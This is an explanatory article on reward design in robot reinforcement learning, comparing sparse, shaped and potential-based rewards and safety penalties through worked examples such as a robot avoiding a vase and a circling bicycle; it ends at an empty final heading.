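# Reward design for safety-critical robot reinforcement learning: sparse rewards, shaped rewards and the cost of safety terms

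## How robots learn from sparse rewards, shaped rewards and safety terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers use it to teach robots to walk, grasp and drive, mostly in simulators. They write a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and a learning algorithm works out the movements by searching for behaviour that earns the highest total score. If the rule leaves out a harm, the robot loses no reward for causing it. Reward design therefore affects safety as well as task performance when a robot weighs a hundred kilograms or pushes a wire through an artery.

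### A robot, a room and a vase

Suppose a wheeled robot has to cross a room, and a vase stands directly between the robot and its goal. This example is adapted from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), where a robot has to move a box across a room.

At each moment the robot is in some *state*: its position, heading and speed, and the position of the vase. It takes an *action*, such as a speed and a steering angle for the next half second. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does, and training consists of changing the policy. After every action the reward function produces a number, the *reward*. One attempt at the task, from the start until the robot arrives or time runs out, is an *episode*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and designers usually shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* $\gamma$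 for each step of delay:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward received 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The algorithm searches for the policy with the highest average return.

The goal is 5 metres away, and the robot moves half a metre per step. The straight route takes 10 steps but hits the vase. A wide detour, made of two straight 3.5-metre legs, takes 14 steps and avoids it.

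The simplest reward gives 1 on arrival and 0 at every other step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the straight route returns 0.91 and the detour 0.88, so the best policy breaks the vase to save four steps. Without discounting, both routes return 1, so the reward still gives the robot no reason to save the vase. A robot that starts by moving at random receives only zeros, and so learns nothing, until it happens to reach the goal.

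To help the robot learn, the designer can subtract a tenth of the remaining distance, in metres, at every step. A move towards the goal then scores better than a move away from it, so the robot has something to learn from straight away. But the straight route now returns −1.28 and the detour −2.77, so a term meant only to speed up learning has made the penalty for going round the vase about forty times as large as before. Deflesselle, Daniel and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of distance rewards for a four-wheel-steering rover in *Towards Safe Maneuvering of Double-Ackermann-Steering Robots with a Soft Actor-Critic Framework*. The rover cannot turn on the spot, so it sometimes has to drive away from its target to line up with it, and a distance reward penalises it for doing so.

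Finally, the designer can subtract a penalty when the robot hits the vase, which on the straight route happens at the fifth step.

| Reward | Straight through the vase | Around it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Goal plus distance | −1.28 | −2.77 |
| Goal plus distance, collision penalty of 1 | −2.24 | −2.77 |
| Goal plus distance, collision penalty of 5 | −6.08 | −2.77 |

The robot avoids breaking the vase when the penalty is 5, but not when it is 1. A penalty of 1 would have been enough with the goal-only reward, where the straight route would score −0.05 and the detour 0.88. So a designer cannot tell whether a safety penalty is large enough without looking at the rest of the reward.

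Published rewards often have this structure. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a car-like robot to get out of narrow dead ends. The robot gains 500 points for reaching the goal and loses 500 for a crash and 100 for a minor collision. It also gains small amounts at every step for moving, turning and travelling towards the exit. The penalty for any collision is meant to far outweigh these small rewards, because a collision can leave the car in a position it cannot recover from and can damage a real robot's sensors. The reward for moving and turning is meant to discourage freezing, but a car driving in circles would collect it too, so the goal reward has to be large enough to make leaving the better option.

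### How often the reward informs, and what it measures

The choice between sparse and shaped rewards involves two questions that people tend to discuss as one: how often the reward carries information, and whether it measures an outcome or prescribes a method.

*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) formally defines sparsity by how often rewards occur. Reward density is the share of all possible state transitions whose reward is higher than the usual base reward, and a task has sparse rewards if its density is above zero but far below one. The same paper argues that sparsity alone is a poor guide to difficulty, which is easy to believe because a robot driving at random will quickly find a goal that takes up half the room.

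A number at every step does not make a reward dense. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, study a reward of −1 per step until the robot arrives. The number is always the same, so one step looks as good as another and only the totals for whole episodes differ. Vasan and colleagues call this an extreme form of sparse reward. (By the density formula it scores exactly zero, which strictly speaking puts it outside the definition of sparse. The spirit of the definition surely includes it.)

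Whether a reward measures an outcome or prescribes how to reach it is a separate question, and a small change to the reward can change the answer. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* compares several rewards for a robot on a grid, without discounting. With −1 per step until the goal, the return is minus the travel time, so the best policy is the fastest one. A designer trying to help the robot might instead give +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. The return then counts steps towards the goal, so a robot that moves back and forth forever collects more reward than one that arrives. Giving 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other does get the robot there, as long as the designer was right about which steps lead to the goal and the goal doesn't move. In the room with the vase, a designer who marked the straight line as the correct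 route would have penalised the robot for going around the vase instead of breaking it.

A reward can be dense without prescribing much about how a robot should act. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) trains a simulated car mainly on route completion, rewarding it at each step for the percentage of the route it has just covered. This reward is dense because almost every moment of driving changes it. The designers meant it to specify "what to do, not how to do it", so the car has to learn its own speed, lane position and when to brake. It can't earn extra reward by shuffling back and forth, because there is only 100% of the route to complete. Many earlier driving rewards are just as dense but add up terms for closeness to a desired speed, position and heading, which hand-written rules compute. Those terms prescribe how to drive, so poor rules produce a poor reward for the car to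 learn from.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) treats reward shaping as any guidance that goes beyond measuring desired outcomes. By that definition, a collision penalty need not be shaping, even though engineers often add it alongside the distance term. A broken vase, for example, is an outcome that people care about, so a reward that omits it is incomplete. A penalty for changing lanes, which one published driving reward included, instead prescribes a style of driving. Knox and colleagues point out that it would discourage a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

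Penalties for coming close to an obstacle are harder to classify. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses a cost that starts some distance from the obstacle's surface. The cost applies before any collision, so it prescribes a way of driving, but it does so to prevent a bad outcome. The designers chose it because it changes the best policy from one that nearly grazes the obstacle to one that keeps a gap. They contrast it with potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged.

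### What each approach has going for it

The main argument for sparse rewards is that they do not build in the designer's idea of how the robot should do the task. Vasan and colleagues warn that guiding rewards do, and that this can bias the robot's final behaviour. In their tests with a simulated arm, distance-based guiding rewards made learning faster, but arms trained with a reward of −1 per step performed better in the end.

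With a sparse reward, the robot may never reach the goal and so never learn anything. One way around this is *hindsight experience replay*, which relabels a failed episode as if the place the robot reached had been the goal. If the robot set out for the door and ended up at the window, the algorithm stores an example of how to get to the window. *RoboBallet* (2025), which describes a planning system for several robots that share a set of reaching tasks, relies entirely on this method. It reports that the method did about as well as even a well-tuned shaped reward, and notes that a good shaped reward is hard to design and specific to one type of task. Hindsight experience replay only works for tasks whose goal can be changed after the episode. It also doesn't help the robot learn to avoid breaking a vase, because changing the goal doesn't change whether the vase broke.

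A better starting policy also helps. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes that many recent robotics projects use only sparse outcome rewards, and that much current work fine-tunes policies pretrained at large scale. The two trends are probably connected, since a robot that already succeeds occasionally has successes to learn from. The paper also notes that researchers still put a lot of effort into denser rewards, which they write by hand or derive from demonstrations and from models that interpret images.

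The first argument for shaped rewards is that they can make learning feasible. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes typical hand-made terms for a robot arm, which reward the robot for bringing the gripper to an object and the object to its target. These terms use information about the task that the robot does not have, and the paper warns that they may lead to a worse final policy.

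The other argument, that extra terms can penalise harm the goal omits, matters more for safety. Without such a term, nothing in the reward discourages the robot in the room from breaking the vase. But Amodei and colleagues note that a penalty for breaking the vase protects only the vase. The robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every such disruption.

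Safety terms can also stop a robot from doing anything. Early in training, a robot with the goal-only reward and a heavy collision penalty rarely reaches the goal and often hits the vase, so moving about earns a negative return on average while standing still earns zero. Standing still is then a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy would do better. *Trajectory First* (2025) produced this effect on purpose by greatly increasing the collision penalties in a button-pressing task. Domino, an existing method for learning a set of diverse policies, then produced policies that never touched the button and had returns near zero. When the researchers first ran a phase that placed the learner close to successful behaviour, all the policies solved the task under the same heavy penalties, though their returns also fell. The task was therefore still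 possible under the heavy penalties, which had only made it hard to start learning.

Deflesselle and colleagues combined a sparse goal reward with safety terms for their rover. The rover receives −1 for each step it is away from the target, 1 at the target, −10 when it comes within 5 centimetres of the obstacle and −100 when it leaves the 8-metre-square work area. Hindsight replay compensates for the limited guidance from the sparse goal reward. In simulation, the rover reached 97% of targets from the training set-up and 95% of newly drawn targets, against 29% and 24% for an earlier method that used reward shaping. These results are encouraging, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the new system also used hindsight replay and a different learning algorithm. The results come from a single training seed and do not include a separate count of collisions.

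### Penalties, terminations and constraints

A *safety term* is any part of the training objective that discourages harm, and it usually takes one of three forms. A *penalty* is a negative reward for a harmful event or state, such as a collision or excessive force. A *termination* ends the episode at the violation, so the robot loses all the reward it could still have earned. A *constraint* limits a measured quantity, such as average contact force, and the policy must stay within that limit while maximising reward.

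Ending an episode when the robot fails deters failure only if the robot would have earned more reward by continuing. Under a reward of −1 per step, ending early increases the total reward unless the designer adds a penalty for failure. Constraints remove the need to set a penalty for each collision, but they usually limit only the long-run total, so some failures are still allowed. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) consider constraints suitable where some failures are tolerable, but want something stricter for robots that can fall over.

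### Harm in training and harm after deployment

A robot learns from a collision penalty by colliding, so it will normally hit a vase many times before it learns to steer around it. These collisions do no physical damage in a simulator, but in a real room they break many vases, even if the finished policy is perfectly safe.

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the field as covering safety during learning, deployment, or both. Safety during learning requires different measures from safety during deployment. Amodei and colleagues illustrate safety during learning with a cleaning robot that should try different ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Penalizing the robot afterwards is no use because it must not do this even once.

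Daneshmand and colleagues give the learner a safe region, and whenever the robot leaves it, a separate recovery controller takes over and brings the robot back towards a stable posture. Compared with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, this method reduced the number of falls during training by factors of about 255, 43 and 21 on three simulated walking robots, and final performance was as good or better. The method needs a working recovery controller before training begins, and that controller stays on after training. The experiments also used amounts of practice that only a simulator can supply, and the researchers explicitly do not claim that the method is practical on hardware.

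Another approach is to let the robot make its damaging mistakes in simulation. *SLAC* (2025) first trains a robot in a simulator to learn a useful repertoire of movements, with safety terms that penalize collisions, excessive force, large actions and abrupt changes of action. The robot then uses that repertoire to learn its actual tasks on real hardware, so the safety terms applied in simulation protect it during real-world training.

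Most studies of reward design are done entirely in simulation. When they report a collision rate, it is usually the finished policy's rate in simulated tests. Many papers do not report how many collisions the robot had during training. A real robot with the same policy may collide more or less often, depending on how closely the simulator matches the room where it operates.

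## A simulated bicycle and potential-based shaping

The reward in an early bicycle simulation had the same flaw as Knox's grid reward of +1 for each step towards the goal, which gave the highest total reward to a robot that never arrived. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters around the starting point", and they noted that their reward function rewarded this (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

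### Why every loop earned reward

Suppose the bicycle earns 1 point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses none for moving away, with no discounting. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, its distance from a far-off goal varies by 60 metres, so each lap earns 60 points. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points, once. Seventeen laps earn 1,020, and the bicycle can keep circling. A bonus for arriving only increases the number of laps after which circling earns more. With a bonus of 10,000 points, that number is 184.

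A time penalty does not necessarily help either. In Klassen's smaller example, four places lie in a row with the goal beyond the last one. The rider loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each step to the right, a step right earns 2 points and a step left loses 1, so the rider gains a point on each round trip and does best by never finishing. Subtracting 3 points for each step to the left fixes this, because a round trip then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

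The more recent *CycleRL* (2026) instead trains a bicycle to hold a commanded speed and heading, so it would lose reward by riding in circles. The bicycle also earns a constant survival reward for every time step it stays in operation, and the episode ends if it leans past 45 degrees. The designers had to give the speed and heading terms more weight than the survival reward, because otherwise the bicycle might learn to stand still.

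### The potential rule

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned the repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. When the robot moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives its usual reward plus

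$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

To see what this adds to the return, write out the first three steps of an episode, discounting each as usual:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big)=\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The robot gains $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ on arriving at $s_1$ and loses the same amount on leaving it, and likewise for $s_2$. Over $N$ steps the intermediate terms cancel, as in any telescoping sum, and the added return is $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$. It depends on where the robot started, where it ended and how many steps it took, but not on the route.

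Without discounting, potential-based shaping rewards sum to zero over a closed loop. The circling bicycle earns 60 points in the half of each lap when it approaches the goal and loses 60 in the other half.

With discounting, the shaping rewards over a single loop need not sum to zero. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that people sometimes overstate this part of the result. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a bicycle standing still 100 metres from the goal has a potential of −100 before and after each step, so it earns $0.99\times(-100)+100 = 1$ point per step. If it stands there forever, its discounted total is 100. A bicycle that rides to the goal, where the potential is 0, also collects a discounted total of exactly 100 from shaping. The old flaw does not return, because shaping favours neither bicycle and the original reward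 decides between them.

The same result follows from looking at individual actions. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best return the robot can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Klassen substitutes the shaped reward into the standard equation for these values and shows that each becomes $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays best. The values of any policy change in the same way, so a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original task. This matters in practice because training rarely finds the exact optimum. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

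### What the theorem covers

The guarantee requires a potential that depends only on the state and stays fixed during training, and the shaping term must use the same discount factor as the task. In a task that never ends, the potential must also be bounded, so that $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ goes to zero as $N$ grows. Without discounting, Ng and colleagues assume that every policy eventually reaches a final state with no further reward. A bicycle that can circle forever technically violates this assumption, unless it eventually falls over. Devlin and Kudenko later extended the result to potentials that change during training, provided that each transition uses the old state's potential at the time the agent left it and the new state's potential at the time the agent arrived.

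Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, adding a potential-based term is the only change of this kind that is safe in every environment. Any other added reward leads the learner to a worse policy in at least one environment, though not necessarily in all of them. In the room with the vase, for example, the plain distance term did not change the ranking of the two routes, but nobody could have known this without knowing the room.

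Designers who can assume more about the task therefore have more freedom. Bahrpeyma reviews several such methods, mostly for exploration bonuses, which reward a learner for visiting unfamiliar states. One uses the learner's value estimates to correct the bonus so that worse actions remain worse. Its guarantee holds only if training settles on a stable policy. This is an assumption about the learning algorithm, and it is harder to check than the form of a reward.

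### Where an episode ends

Most robot training runs in episodes that end at a goal, a crash or a time limit. The sum then keeps its last term, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, and the robot's actions affect which state it ends in. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this breaks the guarantee. One final state gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while another gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. From a neighbouring state with zero potential, entering the first earns $100+10\gamma$ and entering the second earns $1000\gamma$. Shaping therefore favours the state with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1, as it nearly always is in practice.

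Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero at whatever state an episode ends in, even if it ends because of a time limit. The same state can keep its usual potential when the robot passes through it partway through another episode. Setting the final potential to zero cancels whatever the robot gained or lost from shaping along the way.

This detail matters for safety because engineers often end an episode at a collision. Suppose the potential is the number of metres covered, and a robot crashes after 8 metres. If the potential at the crash stays at 8, the robot keeps 8 points for its progress, so shaping rewards a crash far along the route more than one near the start. If the final potential is zero, the robot loses those 8 points when it crashes.

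### A first guess at the return

The theorem concerns which policy is best and leaves open whether shaping makes learning faster. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains where any benefit comes from. Many algorithms keep a table of *Q-values*, estimates of the return that will follow each action in each state, and correct them after every step. Wiewiora compares two learners that go through the same experiences. One receives potential-based shaping. The other receives no shaping, but its initial estimates are higher by $\Phi(s)$. After a step with reward $r$, the corrections they make are proportional to the two sides of this equation:

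$$r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a')+\Phi(s')\big]-\big[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\big]$$

The two sides are equal, so the two learners' estimates always differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$. This difference is the same for every action in a state, and the usual rules for choosing actions depend only on how the actions' estimates compare, so both learners behave identically. A potential is therefore an initial guess at the return. Bahrpeyma cautions that the exact equivalence applies to tables of values and may not carry over to the neural networks that most robots now use.

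The ideal guess would be the true best return from each state, because the learner would then have nothing left to learn. Ng and colleagues approximated it in a grid where each move earned a reward of -1 and went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. A robot heading for the goal makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per move, so they estimated the return as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A bad guess can slow learning considerably. Wiewiora warns that if estimates start below their true values, finding the goal even once may take a time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

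Even a perfect potential can fail when it does not match the learner's starting estimates. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the true best return as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid. Learning was fast when the initial Q-values were 0 or 0.01, but with initial values of −1 or 1 the learner had not converged after 100,000 steps. If the estimates start too high, every untried action looks better than the right one, and if they start too low, the first mediocre action tried looks good.

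Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential of every state except final ones. In theory this does not change which policy is best, but in their tests it often determined whether learning worked at all. In Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, they used the car's speed as the potential. Only two of the constants they tested led to policies that reliably solved it. In a grid with a penalty of 1 point per step, the constant they recommend produced a large positive reward for ending an episode anywhere. Some runs got stuck returning to a square where time had once run out, although with unlimited training they should have recovered.

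Discounting can also give individual shaping rewards the wrong sign. A bicycle 100 metres from its goal that rides half a metre away in one step earns about 0.5 points with $\gamma = 0.99$, because the discount shrinks the negative potential by more than the extra distance increases it. The totals over a whole episode are still correct, but a learner has no reliable estimate of them at the start of training.

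### A running humanoid

Most tests of potential-based shaping have used grids and other small problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a simulation of the MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot, with the arms fixed and the policy controlling ten leg joints. The baseline rewarded the robot for matching commanded forward and turning speeds, with small penalties for jerky or forceful movement. If the robot tipped too far, moved too fast or struck itself, the episode ended with a penalty of 100.

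They then added three guiding terms, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs. In one version, the robot earned these rewards at every step for being in the desired posture. In the other, the same quantities served as potentials, so the robot earned reward only for improving its posture and lost reward when it got worse. They trained each version and the baseline ten times and scored them all on the baseline reward alone, so the guiding terms could not inflate the results.

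All three reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher, but Jeon and colleagues call the gain in speed marginal. Its results also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for the direct terms and 2.03 for the baseline.

The difference was larger when they varied the weight of each guiding term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Performance changed little with potential-based terms, but heavily weighted direct terms made the robot hold the prescribed posture at the expense of running well. The reward for an upright torso did the most harm, since a runner's torso naturally leans and rocks. Even at the tuned weights, robots with direct terms ran at an average body height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly as prescribed, while those with potential-based terms ran at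 0.639 metres.

The baseline robots ran with their legs turned inward and often failed in fast turns. Both kinds of guidance corrected this, even though a potential-based term should not change the best policy. Jeon and colleagues suspect that the inward stance helped the robot stay up early in training and then persisted. If so, the stance was a local optimum, and the guidance steered training away from it.

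The potential-based terms also were not quite potential-based. Discounting them made learning unstable, so Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping terms while keeping 0.99 for the rest of training. They acknowledge that this technically gives up the guarantee. A line of algebra shows by how much:

$$\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\big[\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$$

The first part is proper shaping, and the second is a direct posture reward at 1% of the potential's weight. With the weights they chose, this reward is between a hundredth and a five-hundredth of the corresponding direct terms, so the best policy probably changed very little. The evidence comes from one simulated robot, but it supports using potentials to make guiding terms easier to tune, even where they don't speed up learning much.

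### Why a safety penalty cannot be a potential

Potential-based guidance is safe to add because it doesn't change which policy is best, but this also makes it useless as a deterrent. Suppose the designer of the robot in the room with the vase tries to protect the vase by giving its position a potential of −5, with 0 everywhere else. The robot loses 4.95 points when it drives into the vase and gets 5 back when it moves on. After discounting, the two cancel, and the route through the vase is still the best. If hitting the vase ended the episode instead, the potential there would have to be zero, so the robot would receive no penalty.

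So a potential-based term can help a robot find a safe policy only if the underlying reward already favours one. Müller and Kudenko make the same point about goals, noting that potential-based shaping cannot make ending at the goal better than ending elsewhere if the original reward does not. A penalty meant to change the best policy therefore cannot be potential-based, and the obstacle cost in *Positive Safety Margins* is not.

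A potential around the vase could still prevent some breakages during training. Wiewiora's equivalence means that it acts as a low initial value estimate for that spot, so the robot would tend to keep away until experience corrected the estimate. But the robot would become less careful with further practice, because nothing in the reward protects the vase.

Potentials are more useful alongside a real penalty. In the room, the plain distance term penalised the detour so heavily that a collision penalty of 1 no longer kept the robot from hitting the vase. Suppose the designer instead uses minus a tenth of the distance to the goal as a potential. The robot starts 5 metres from the goal, at a potential of −0.5, so shaping adds 0.5 to the return of each route.

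| Reward | Straight through the vase | Around it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Goal plus a potential of −5 at the vase | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Goal plus distance as a potential | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Goal plus distance as a potential, collision penalty of 1 | 0.45 | 1.38 |

The robot still gets guidance at every step, but the gap between the routes is as small as with the goal reward alone. Any collision penalty above about 0.04 now makes the detour the better route, whereas the penalty had to exceed about 1.5 with the plain distance term.

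## Robot arms and a parking robot trained with sparse rewards

A potential helps only if the designer can guess how close each state is to success, which is often hard when a robot arm is handling objects. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep the reward sparse while helping the robot learn more from each attempt.

### Why random movement rarely finds the goal

Suppose an arm has to reach a box, grip it and put it down on a mark, and random movement gets each stage right one time in 50. The arm would complete all three stages about one time in 125,000, and with a fourth stage, about one time in 6 million. If it is rewarded only for completing the whole task, it has nothing to learn from until its first success.

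Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, use a row of $n$ switches to illustrate the problem with sparse rewards. Each episode starts from a random setting, and the program has $n$ steps to reach a random target setting by flipping one switch per step. It receives −1 at every step until it reaches the target. An episode passes through at most $n+1$ of the $2^n$ possible settings. With 13 switches, random flipping therefore succeeds at most once in about 585 episodes, and with 40 switches at most once in about 27 billion.

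In tests, a standard algorithm solved the problem with up to 13 switches. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar settings would not help with 40 switches, because there are too many settings to visit. With hindsight experience replay, the same algorithm solved it with 50 switches.

### One failed push

Andrychowicz and colleagues then applied the method to a simulated Fetch arm, which has seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. In the pushing task, the arm receives 0 at each step when the box is at its target and −1 otherwise. For example, the target might be 30 cm to the right of the box, with a tolerance of 7 cm. In a five-step episode, the arm misses the box twice, then hits it and pushes it 12 cm.

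| Step | Box position afterwards | Reward, target at 30 cm | Reward, target at 12 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 4 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 9 cm | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 cm | −1 | 0 |

The algorithm stores the five steps with the real target and a reward of −1 each. It then stores a second copy in which the target is at 12 cm, where the box ended up, and recalculates the rewards so that the push counts as a success. When the algorithm later draws stored steps at random to update its value estimates, it learns that pushing the box this way is a good choice if the target is at 12 cm.

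The second copy is accurate because the target influenced which movements the arm chose but not how the box responded to them. The method needs a policy that takes the target as an input, so that what it learns about a 12 cm target can carry over to a 30 cm one. It also needs an *off-policy* learning algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen for another purpose. As the arm gets better at moving the box, the box ends up farther away, so the relabelled targets become harder without any planning by the designer.

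The choice of new target also matters. In the pushing task, using the box's final position was enough. In the sliding task, where the arm has to hit a puck hard enough that it slides to a target beyond the arm's reach, the best results came from relabelling each step with four or eight positions that the puck reached later in the same episode.

Without relabelling, the arm failed to learn pushing, sliding or pick-and-place. An exploration bonus produced some progress on sliding only. With relabelling, the arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly. The researchers then put the pick-and-place policy on a physical Fetch robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it in simulation with random errors of about 1 cm in its observations, it succeeded in all five.

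Half of the pick-and-place training episodes started with the box already in the gripper, which made the task easier to learn. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) did not use this starting state, and relabelling alone always failed on the task. An arm that never lifts the box only moves it around the table, so none of the relabelled targets are in the air. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that they could drop the special starting state if some of the real targets were on the table. With relabelling, a robot needs less luck, but it still has to come close to the skill by chance.

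### Distance rewards on the same arm

Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried replacing the sparse reward with one based on the distance between the box and its target. Some versions penalised the distance, and others rewarded the reduction in distance at each step. They also rescaled the rewards, capped large distances and added a term that drew the gripper towards the box. Training with these rewards solved none of the three tasks, with or without relabelling.

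The researchers replaced the task reward with a reward for reducing the distance. This resembles potential-based shaping, but without the task reward there was no original best policy to preserve.

They offer two explanations. One is that the arm was optimising distance, while success depended only on whether the box ended within a set radius of the target. The other is that penalties for moving the box the wrong way discouraged the arm from experimenting. In some runs it learned not to touch the box at all.

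A reward with no safety term can produce the same local optimum as a heavy collision penalty, in which the arm leaves the box alone. Suppose the box is 20 cm from the target and the reward is minus the squared distance in cm. The arm receives −400 per step if it leaves the box alone, but a 5 cm nudge in a random direction lowers the average reward to $-(20^2+5^2)=-425$. Until the arm can control the box, it does better by not touching it. Under the sparse reward, the arm receives −1 whether or not it nudges the box.

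These 2017 results cover one main learning algorithm and fairly simple distance formulas. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite an arm that learned to stack bricks with a carefully weighted five-term cost function, and *RoboBallet* later found little difference between relabelling and a well-tuned shaped reward. The experiment is good evidence against off-the-shelf distance rewards for handling objects, but much weaker evidence against shaping in general.

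### Starting dense and ending sparse

A designer can also start training with a distance reward and then switch to a sparse one. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020) call this method Dense2Sparse in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*. They used it to train a simulated seven-joint arm, switching rewards after a fixed number of episodes.

Their main concern was sensor error. The distance reward relied on a neural network that estimated a block's position from a single camera, with an average error of about 1.4 cm. If $d$ is the estimated distance in metres from the gripper to the block, the reward was 1 within 3 cm and $1-\tanh(10d)$ beyond that. When the estimate is off by 9 cm, the arm receives only about 0.28 per step at the real block but 1 per step at the estimated position, where there is no block. The sparse reward for reaching depended on whether the arm actually touched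 the block, so camera error could not affect it.

With the camera in its normal position, arms trained on the sparse reward alone reached the block in 95% of tests, and arms trained with the distance reward or Dense2Sparse reached it in 100%. When Luo and colleagues shifted the camera by 5 and 10 degrees, success with the sparse reward alone fell to 50% and 33%, while Dense2Sparse stayed at about 100%. In a harder task, the arm had to grasp and lift the block with the camera in its normal position. Dense2Sparse succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 65% for the distance reward and 60% for the sparse reward.

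The sparse reward was accurate even with a shifted camera, but on its own it did badly because the arm had to act on wrong position estimates and rarely received a reward that could teach it to compensate. Luo and colleagues attribute the success of Dense2Sparse to using the distance reward to get the arm roughly to the block and then the sparse reward to correct the bias. The evidence comes from simulation, with three training runs per method on the reaching task. The "sparse" reward for lifting also gave partial credit for touching and grasping the block, so it was not fully sparse.

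Sensor error matters for safety terms as well. If a robot estimates its distance to an obstacle from a misaligned camera, a penalty for coming too close applies in the wrong place. A penalty that depends on actual contact does not have this problem, though the robot has to hit something to receive it. (Designers can schedule penalties too, for instance by adding them late in training.)

### A parking robot with two safety penalties

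Deflesselle and colleagues combined relabelling with safety terms to train a rover of about 100 kg to reach a target near a single obstacle. The rover has to back away from some targets to line up with them. For relabelling, the researchers used 16 alternative targets taken from places the rover reached later in the same episode.

Relabelling moves the target but not the obstacle or the boundary of the permitted area, so the relabelled copies keep the penalties of 10 for coming within 5 cm of the obstacle and 100 for leaving the area. If the rover passes too close to the obstacle and stops in the wrong place, the algorithm can treat the attempt as a success at reaching that place, but the penalty still applies.

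Training took 300,000 steps, or about two hours of driving at 40 decisions per second. The rover reached at least 95% of its targets and took fairly direct routes. On a measure that equals 1 when every attempt succeeds by the shortest path, it scored 0.90 for targets from the training set-up and 0.87 for new ones. The earlier method scored 0.17 and 0.14.

The researchers did not train a rover without the penalties or with penalties of a different size, so their results don't show whether the penalties prevented collisions or made the rover reach fewer targets. It is also unclear whether a run with a collision could count as a success. In the paper's problem statement, the rover must avoid the obstacle, but the success criterion given for the experiments is only getting within 15 cm of the target.

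The obstacle also stood in the same place throughout training, and the new targets came from the same region as the old ones. The rover may have learned to avoid one spot rather than obstacles in general.

The penalty for coming close to the obstacle is also fairly small. The rover loses 10 points for a step within 5 cm of it, instead of the usual 1. The extra 9 points equal the penalty for nine steps of delay, or a little under a quarter of a second. Ignoring discounting, the rover would therefore score higher by coming that close for one step if this saved it more than a quarter of a second. It is unknown whether the rover ever did this.

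### Pretrained policies fine-tuned on success alone

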